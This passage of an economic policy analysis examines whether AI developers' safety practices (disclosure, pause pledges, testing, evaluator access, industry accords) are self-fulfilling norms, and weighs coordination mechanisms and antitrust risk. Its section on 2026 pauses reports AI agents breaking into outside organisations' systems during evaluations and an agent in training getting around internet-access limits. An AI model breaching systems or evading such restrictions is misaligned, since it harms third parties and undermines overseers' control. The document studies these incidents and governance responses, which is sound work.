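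Customers seem to explain part of that choice. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling only to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into a model, such as its training data. A bank that has to answer for its suppliers may insist on this information, while someone who uses a chatbot at home probably won't. This is Manski's case of firms that behave alike because they face similar circumstances.

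The leading developers score in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. Concern for reputation can sustain a norm under those conditions, and a middling score would be safe only as long as the other companies stayed in the middle too. The suggestion is reasonable, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and the scores would look the same if these companies simply had similar secrets to protect.

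The record on system cards is more mixed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

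Google and OpenAI justified their lapses by the kind of release involved, and neither pointed to a rival, so three lapses in four months may not be the start of a cascade. Both explanations imply that a full release of a leading model should come with a card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching without a card. They would have had little reason to complain if they thought launching without one was normal. In Bicchieri's terms, publishing a card looks like a social norm, because people disapprove of those who break it.

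If so, the self-fulfilling norm in disclosure is partly a good one. Developers expect each other to publish something with a major release, and they usually do. The content and timing of these documents vary too much for a single norm to explain. Many companies seem to have thresholds close to 0 or 100 percent, so correcting their beliefs about rivals would do little to change what they publish.

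### Pledges to pause

Several developers used to promise to stop training or releasing models if their safeguards fell behind. Their later frameworks contain more commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Developer | Earlier pledge | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety procedures can't keep up | February 2026: delay only with a significant lead, or if relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
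| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays critical after safeguards | April 2025: may lower requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back a model, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready | April 2026: no effective pause commitment, in a reviewer's judgement |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development if risk is critical | April 2026: may revisit safeguards as "industry practices evolve" |

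Anthropic's change is the best documented. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original sentence, which required the company to pause training temporarily if its progress outran its ability to follow its own procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. In Version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, writing of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

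Anthropic said it relaxed its pledge because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do frontier research that might make AI safer. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so its decision rested on what it expected its rivals to do.

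Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That version defines a highly capable model as one that can compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead.

The other obligation to delay applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay as needed until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

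The clause about careful competitors amounts to a threshold of 100 percent. If all six developers in the earlier model adopted it and had highly capable AI systems, the clause would bind them all when every one was careful, and a single careless developer would release the other five. Both outcomes would be stable, as in a stag hunt. A careless start-up far behind the frontier would not release anyone, because the clause counts only competitors that have a highly capable system or soon will.

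The demand for strong evidence makes the clause weaker than it looks. If all five of Anthropic's rivals are careful, but each has only a 90 percent chance of proving it, the chance that all five can is about 59 percent. The clause would then fail to bind Anthropic in about two cases out of five, even though everyone was behaving well. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

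Later revisions softened the conditions a little. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same clauses but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This wording doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause, but it leaves the company free to pause without waiting for anyone else.

People disagree about how unconditional the old policy was. An Anthropic insider writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving personal views, that earlier versions always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that the text was clearly presented as unconditional, which makes the change massive. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also describe the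 old policy as a commitment to pause. Both readings have some support, because the earlier policy made a clear commitment but reserved the right to change it. A rival that had read that reservation would have trusted the commitment less.

OpenAI's clause sets more limits on lowering safeguards. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system that poses the relevant danger without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, says publicly that it is doing so, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If every developer kept to such a rule, each could weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but never to the rival's level. The rule doesn't call for any response from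 a careful developer when its rivals improve their safeguards.

Google DeepMind was blunter in its 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's reference to industry practice is so vague that it could justify either stronger or weaker safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute report finds that all four companies have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. One reviewer writes that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz also relays the question of why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

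OpenAI adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, and Google DeepMind had made its own adoption conditional two months before that, so the others did not simply follow Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta did publish new frameworks within eight weeks of Anthropic's, but the same report links the recent revisions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, which put pressure on all the companies at once. Fiercer competition could also have weakened each pledge separately. The sequence is consistent with both a norm unravelling and a common shock, and four companies are too few to tell them apart.

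### What the grades add

The institute's grades give some idea of how much practice differs between companies. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, and sent each company a survey. Seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, and each decided how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six results. The scale runs from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

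| Company | Summer 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). (OpenAI has a C in the 2026 report's table but a C+ in its text.) Of the seven companies in both editions, six scored slightly higher in 2026, including all four that had weakened their pledges. Small differences mean little, because the institute changed some indicators and added a reviewer. But a general decline towards the worst practice would still have been easy to see in the scores. Apart from xAI's fall, the order of the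 companies hardly changed.

The grades measure openness as well as safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't complete the survey. These four companies also have the lowest scores. xAI had answered in earlier editions, so some of the drop in its score may come from not answering this time. The indicators include whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

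In a two-page summary of the report, the Future of Life Institute (2026) states that it aims to counter competitive pressure with reputational pressure by making companies' practices comparable. If this works, the companies near the top respond to the comparison and those near the bottom ignore it. The scores roughly fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if the leading companies simply had larger safety teams.

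The companies' overall safety grades vary too widely, from C+ to F, to reflect a single norm for safety as a whole, but the companies may still all omit the same practice. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that are as capable as people or more so, the best grade is D+ and six of the nine companies fail. The experts found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies. A self-fulfilling norm could explain this shared weakness, but a simpler possible explanation is that nobody yet knows how to write a credible plan.

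### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

The strongest counter-evidence on pledges is what two of the companies did in 2026. In July, during an evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

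At about the same time, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

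OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with software tools.

None of these pauses depended on a competitor pausing first. A developer that always did better by pressing ahead, or that needed all its rivals to stop too, would not have paused, but the incidents had changed the payoffs. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and the prospect of a worse accident, so pausing may be its best choice whatever its rivals do. In the six-developer model, this is a large private benefit that lowers a developer's threshold to 0. Each company had its own incidents within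 a few months, so their pauses look like separate responses to similar shocks, and there is no sign that either followed the other.

The pauses were also limited. A company can stop some of its training for a few weeks to fix a known fault, even if it could not sustain a year-long stop over a possible danger. The old pledges covered that second, open-ended kind of pause, and the leading companies still wait for each other before starting one. When Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a wider pause in 2026, none offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute notes that each made the pause depend on several companies in several countries stopping together under terms that everyone could verify.

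Long pauses therefore fit the self-fulfilling account best of the practices examined here. Developers say in advance that they would stop if their rivals did, and Anthropic has partly bound itself to do so. No developer has yet had to keep such a promise, and a company that expected its rivals never to stop could make one without expecting to have to pause. Short pauses after an accident fit the account badly, because a developer that is alarmed enough stops without considering what others will do.

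## Changing what developers expect of each other

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI developers said that the industry should slow down, but most of what they proposed depends on companies acting together. If each developer would slow down once it was sure that its rivals would too, it only has to become confident that they will, and nobody has to pay or punish it. The six-developer model illustrates how many developers have to move, and in what order, when payoffs stay the same.

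### How many developers a pledge needs

Suppose all six developers test minimally and get 10 each, and some then pledge to test fully. The model's payoffs (3 + 3*n* for full testing, 10 + *n* for minimal) give these results.

| Developers in the pledge | A member gets | A member that left would get | An outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
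| 2 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | 18 | 15 | – | – |

A pledge by three developers fails. Each member's payoff falls from 10 to 9, while the payoff of each of the three outsiders rises from 10 to 13 without their doing anything. An outsider that joined would see its payoff drop from 13 to 12, so none joins.

A pledge by four developers is just enough to succeed. Members get 12, and either outsider can go from 14 to 15 by joining. Once one joins, the other gains 3 by following. But until a fifth developer joins, any member could get 13 by leaving, which would put the remaining three back in the failed pledge. The four members therefore have to stay in for perhaps one release, each giving up 1. After that, the pledge could expire and full testing would continue without it.

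The model becomes a prisoner's dilemma in the version where testing permanently lowers a developer's payoff by 4 more. In that version, a pledge by four developers leaves each member with 8. A pledge by five gives each member 11, which beats 10, but the sixth developer prefers to stay out and any member would gain by leaving. Such a pledge would need enforcement for as long as it lasted.

The pledge needs four developers only because all six are identical. When thresholds differ, a smaller pledge can be enough. In the stalled cascade with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, one more developer testing fully would have led all the rest to do the same. A campaigner who could persuade only one company would do better to approach a nearly willing one than the largest or the most reluctant.

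### Pledges that bind only when enough firms sign

A developer may refuse to sign because it fears ending up in a pledge with only three signatories. A pledge that takes effect only once four developers have signed removes that fear, because signing is then never worse than refusing. If fewer than three others sign, the pledge has no effect and the developer still gets 10. If exactly three others sign, its signature puts the pledge into force, and it gets 12 instead of 10 even before the outsiders join. If four or five others sign, it does better by signing than by refusing.

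Everyone might still refuse, because a developer that expects no one else to sign gains nothing by signing and may have to pay lawyers to read the pledge. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). A sponsor promises to pay each signatory a small sum if the pledge falls short of its target. As long as that sum exceeds the cost of signing, a developer gains by signing even if it expects the others to refuse, so all six sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

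Conditional pledges can also attract signatures in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if the target is all six developers. With a target of five, a developer that expected the five others to sign would stay out and get 15 instead of 14. Even after all six had signed, each could gain 1 by quietly breaking its promise, whereas in the coordination game it would lose 3.

The clauses about competitors in developers' safety frameworks are also conditional pledges, with very demanding targets. In the earlier example, Anthropic's clause on careful competitors binds only about 59 percent of the time because it requires strong evidence about all five rivals. It would bind about 92 percent of the time if it required strong evidence about only four, which is all a developer in the model needs to see before testing fully.

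### Leaders and public announcements

One developer could also move first and hope that the others follow. Suppose it tests fully for one release and all five rivals join it at the next. It loses 7 in the first release and gains 8 in each later one. If there is a 90 percent chance after each release that there will be another, the later gains add up to 72 on average. Moving first is then worthwhile if the chance that the others follow is more than about one in ten.

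That looks like a good bet, but it has two difficulties. First, each developer would prefer someone else to lead, because a developer that waits gets 11 in the first release while the leader gets 3. Second, the rivals have little direct reason to follow. Each needs to see four others testing fully, so it will follow the leader only if it expects three more to do the same.

*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) explains how a leader might create that expectation. In its model, each person plays a coordination game with someone from the previous generation and someone from the next. Ordinary people get only unclear information about what happened before them, so someone in a society with a history of low cooperation tends to expect more of it and not to cooperate either. A few people are prominent, so everyone who comes later can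 see what they did. A prominent person who cooperates knows that successors will see it, and each successor knows that the others can see it too. In some societies, this is enough to overturn a norm of low cooperation. The improvement can fade, since later generations have only unclear information about their immediate predecessors.

A leader's influence therefore comes from visibility as much as from size. A developer would gain this visibility by publishing a full record of its outside testing, but not by quietly giving its testers six more weeks.

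In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe similarly argues that people at a public event learn something and also learn that everyone else there has heard it. For example, Apple introduced the Macintosh with an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh worked with few other computers, so it was worth more to each buyer if many people bought it, and each viewer knew that many others were watching. Chwe finds that companies selling goods of this kind favour the most popular programmes and pay more for each viewer they reach.

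For the same reason, private reassurance may not change a practice. Suppose an evaluator meets each of the six developers separately and truthfully tells it that all six would test fully if the others did. Each developer then knows what its rivals want, but not whether they have heard the same thing, so it may still expect them to test minimally and therefore do so itself. If the evaluator tells all six together, each knows that the others have heard it too. Talk alone may still not convince anyone, because even a developer that plans to test minimally has a reason to say it would test fully.

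### Three experiments on changing a practice

In the weakest-link experiments, where everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group, pairs usually reached the best outcome and large groups almost never did. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber therefore started with pairs, who chose effort levels from 1 to 7, and gradually added people until each group had 12. Groups that started with 12 coordinated badly, but some of the groups that grew slowly still maintained high effort at full size. No earlier experiment had achieved this with so many people who could not talk to each other. It mattered that newcomers knew the group's history, because it gave them reason to expect high effort to continue.

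A few careful developers might similarly establish a practice among themselves and admit others one at a time. But Weber could keep the other ten people out of the game until he chose to add them, whereas nobody can keep a careless developer out of the AI market while two careful ones learn to trust each other. If an accident at the careless developer would turn the public against all of them, the careful ones depend on its conduct from the start. Slow growth is more plausible where members mainly benefit from each other's work, as when they share the cost of an evaluation.

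*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) tested how many committed people it takes to replace a practice that everyone already follows. The researchers recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw the same picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one and who made up about 15 to 35 percent of the group. Minorities below 25 percent failed, while those at or above that level won over most of the group, and in one case a single extra person made the difference.

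Two of six developers is more than 25 percent, yet in the model a pledge by two achieves nothing, because the payoffs differ from those in the experiment. In the experiment, neither name for a face is better than the other, and someone who tries the new one too early loses a few cents in one round, whereas a developer in the model that tests fully too early loses 7. The experiment is good evidence that a convention can flip suddenly when a committed minority passes some size, but the 25 percent figure is specific to this game and shouldn't be applied to industries.

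*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) examines a case closer to the one at issue, in which a practice has become worse for most people but leaving it early carries a penalty. Players repeatedly met in pairs, chose between two options and paid a penalty if their choices didn't match. Their preferences gradually shifted from the option they had all been choosing to the other one. A threshold model, which compares the benefit of changing with the penalty for not matching, correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm.

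Many groups stayed with the harmful norm. Letting players set the penalty themselves didn't prevent this, because they set it too high. Most groups switched when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits. This is the best experimental support for changing expectations without changing payoffs, but the researchers knew everyone's preferences and could report them truthfully, and a player who moved early risked only a small fine.

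### What happened in three other industries

A sudden change of this kind took place among dealers on Nasdaq, the US stock exchange. In the early 1990s, share prices there moved in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Any dealer could have offered a better price, but brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer who matched the best quote, so a dealer that improved its price won little business and annoyed its colleagues.

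Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that the gap between buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. For Apple and Intel, where the researchers could see individual quotes, virtually all the dealers made the change together.

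Dealers changed their quotes within a day, although no rule or technology had changed, which fits a practice that each dealer followed because the others did. Because of the publicity, every dealer also knew that the others had read the same story. But the publicity also made quoting wide prices possible evidence of collusion, and the firms eventually paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. Dealers' expectations and payoffs changed on the same morning, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

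The American chemical industry tried a slower approach with weaker results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands in 1984, the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. Members had to promise to follow the codes, but the association did not punish those that ignored them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were also more likely to be members.

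Later work complicates this verdict. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in 2013 that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, but their companion study found that it cut accidents by more than half. One possible reason is that emissions mostly harm the neighbours, while an explosion damages the owner's own plant, which gives companies a strong reason to use what they learn from other members about preventing one. If that is right, a programme without sanctions can spread practices that members want anyway but can't make them adopt costly ones that mainly benefit other people.

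After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators of American nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of how INPO works, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. INPO grades the plants and reveals the grades when the chief executives meet, so those with poor grades have to face their peers. Poor grades can also affect a company's insurance, and the federal regulator can shut a plant down.

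The operators needed those sanctions. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after discovering that staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

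An accident at one AI developer could damage all of them, as was true of the nuclear operators. But most of the utilities served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they lost very little by showing each other how to run safer plants. An AI developer that shares its safety methods with competitors may lose business.

### Embedded evaluators and a matching pledge

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He describes Anthropic's purpose as starting a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety.

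His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. It would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, including offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also endorsed the essay, but that endorsement did not commit his company to admitting evaluators.

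Embedded evaluators could change what developers expect of each other as well as what they do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that voluntary standards will work better if permanent evaluators can verify them. The model supports this argument. In the model, a developer tests fully if it thinks each of its five rivals is more than 70 percent likely to do so. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, it tests minimally, even if all five rivals are testing fully. Reports from evaluators inside those companies could raise its estimate above 70 percent without changing anyone's costs. But the evaluators would have to publish their findings in a form that rivals can compare. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also learn from the same reports that it could safely cut corners.

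ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff, and publish what it learns. Depending on the work, evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

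The agreements are a substantive step, and they came within about two months of Altman's promise. They are not yet the arrangement that Amodei described, because OpenAI presents these studies as a first phase and expects longer embedded work later. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's example caused them. OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under a White House accord. California sued OpenAI in the same week, claiming that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Under that much pressure, OpenAI might have invited evaluators in even if Anthropic had never mentioned them.

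The evaluators' independence matters too, since rivals won't believe a report they think a developer controlled. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one reason for doubt, but another remains because a developer that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that outside auditing will remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle and publish the terms.

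Amodei also describes a quieter form of leadership. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

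If Amodei is right, the mechanism works by showing rivals that they were already losing good engineers. It does not create a self-fulfilling norm, because a company that adopts the practice to attract recruits will drop it when recruits stop caring, whatever its rivals do. But it may lead enough developers to adopt the practice that they then keep it for other reasons. The only evidence is an executive's account of his own company's success.

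### A standards body and a White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning something more formal, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been reported by early December.

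A pledge by three companies fails in the model. The two cases are not quite comparable, because these three are among the largest developers and each counts for more than one of the model's six equal firms. If evaluators and customers adopted the three companies' standard, other developers might have to follow. But Meta may not join willingly. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should answer for its own products.

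The founders have modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and federal law requires most of them to belong. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order that would have provided it lacked enough support in the administration. The companies have not said what powers the new authority would have. Without any powers, it would resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

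The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more members and a lighter standard. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, give an internal team the power to check them, work with an independent external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce them.

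Nvidia mostly sells chips, which leaves five signatories that compete to build leading AI systems. In the model, five developers that test fully can sustain the practice and draw in a sixth. But signing the Accord falls far short of testing fully. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test. One company could give its auditor source code and six months while another gave its auditor a slide presentation, and both could claim to have kept their word. The coalition also lacks Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Chinese developers and France's Mistral did not sign either.

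On 3 December, officials met the companies again and set dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team, an external auditor and an announced process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and should aim for its board committee to have met to review compliance.

A shared deadline is useful even without a penalty. Before 3 December, a company that had not hired an auditor could assume that the others had not hired one either. After 31 December, journalists can ask all six on the same day, and each company will learn what the others did. If five have auditors, the sixth will stand out. But if only two do, the companies will learn that most of them don't take the Accord seriously, and it may collapse sooner than it would have without the dates.

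The deadline may also strain the supply of auditors. Six companies have agreed to hire one within the same few weeks, and few organisations have the skills to examine an advanced model. Some companies may hire an auditor that is available in time but lacks those skills.

Developers have continued to make voluntary pledges. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that in early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft endorsed ten broad principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. A developer can learn little from such an agreement about how long its rivals will test their next models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would replace voluntary pledges with binding rules.

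### When coordination looks like a cartel

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation. A statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

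On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as signs that the companies knew the risk.

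The lawsuit's claims are unproven and may fail, but it exposes a conflict between the law and the most promising ways to change expectations. Public statements work because everyone hears them and knows that the others have heard them, which also makes them good evidence of an agreement. Conditional pledges carry even more legal risk. A pledge such as "We will test for eight weeks if three of our rivals do" is an excellent way out of a stag hunt, but it also closely resembles an offer to collude.

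The antitrust risk varies between practices. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing information about threats and flaws, which American agencies have accepted in cybersecurity since 2014, from discussing release dates, investment or the pace of development. Developers can therefore work on common tests and exchange incident reports at fairly low risk if they don't discuss prices or plans. An agreement on testing time is much harder to defend, because a longer minimum test delays every product, though each company remains free to slow down on its own. Testing time is also the practice that outsiders find hardest to observe, so the law most restricts assurances between developers on the practice where they need them most.

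Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety doesn't need an exemption because the law does not prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

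Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One expert doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against a loss of competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Developers would be making nearly the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

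Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, and in August it withdrew a business review letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter gives some reassurance, but the department can change its mind and a private plaintiff can sue anyway. Requesting one would still be the obvious first step for the planned standards authority, because it takes little effort and the head of the antitrust division has offered to meet any developer with a concern.

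Apart from the law, people have good reason to worry when competitors agree to do less. Nasdaq's dealers also shared a practice they all preferred, and it cost investors money. In the six-developer model, all the developers gain from full testing, but the payoffs don't include the effects on customers, who wait longer for new models and may pay more for old ones. A developer's enthusiasm for a common standard is therefore no evidence that it is good for anyone else.

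Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. He does not dispute that AI needs rules, but he objects to a few companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the matter, but his concern is reasonable. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Smaller developers and customers could help write the standard, and its requirements could depend on how dangerous a model is. These measures would not excuse an agreement to delay products, but they would make it harder to use safety to keep competitors out.

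### The risk of settling too low

A shared standard can also be too weak. Suppose all six developers adopt a modest standard that gives each of them 14. If one developer alone went back to minimal testing, it would get 13, and if it alone moved to full testing, it would get 12, so the modest standard is an equilibrium. Everyone is better off than at 10, but each developer now has a new reason to stay at the modest standard, even though each would get 18 if all of them moved to full testing.

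If the minimum standards of January 2027 reflect what the signatories already do, each company may expect that level of the others for years. The median-effort experiments suggest that this could happen, because nearly every group in them stayed where it started.

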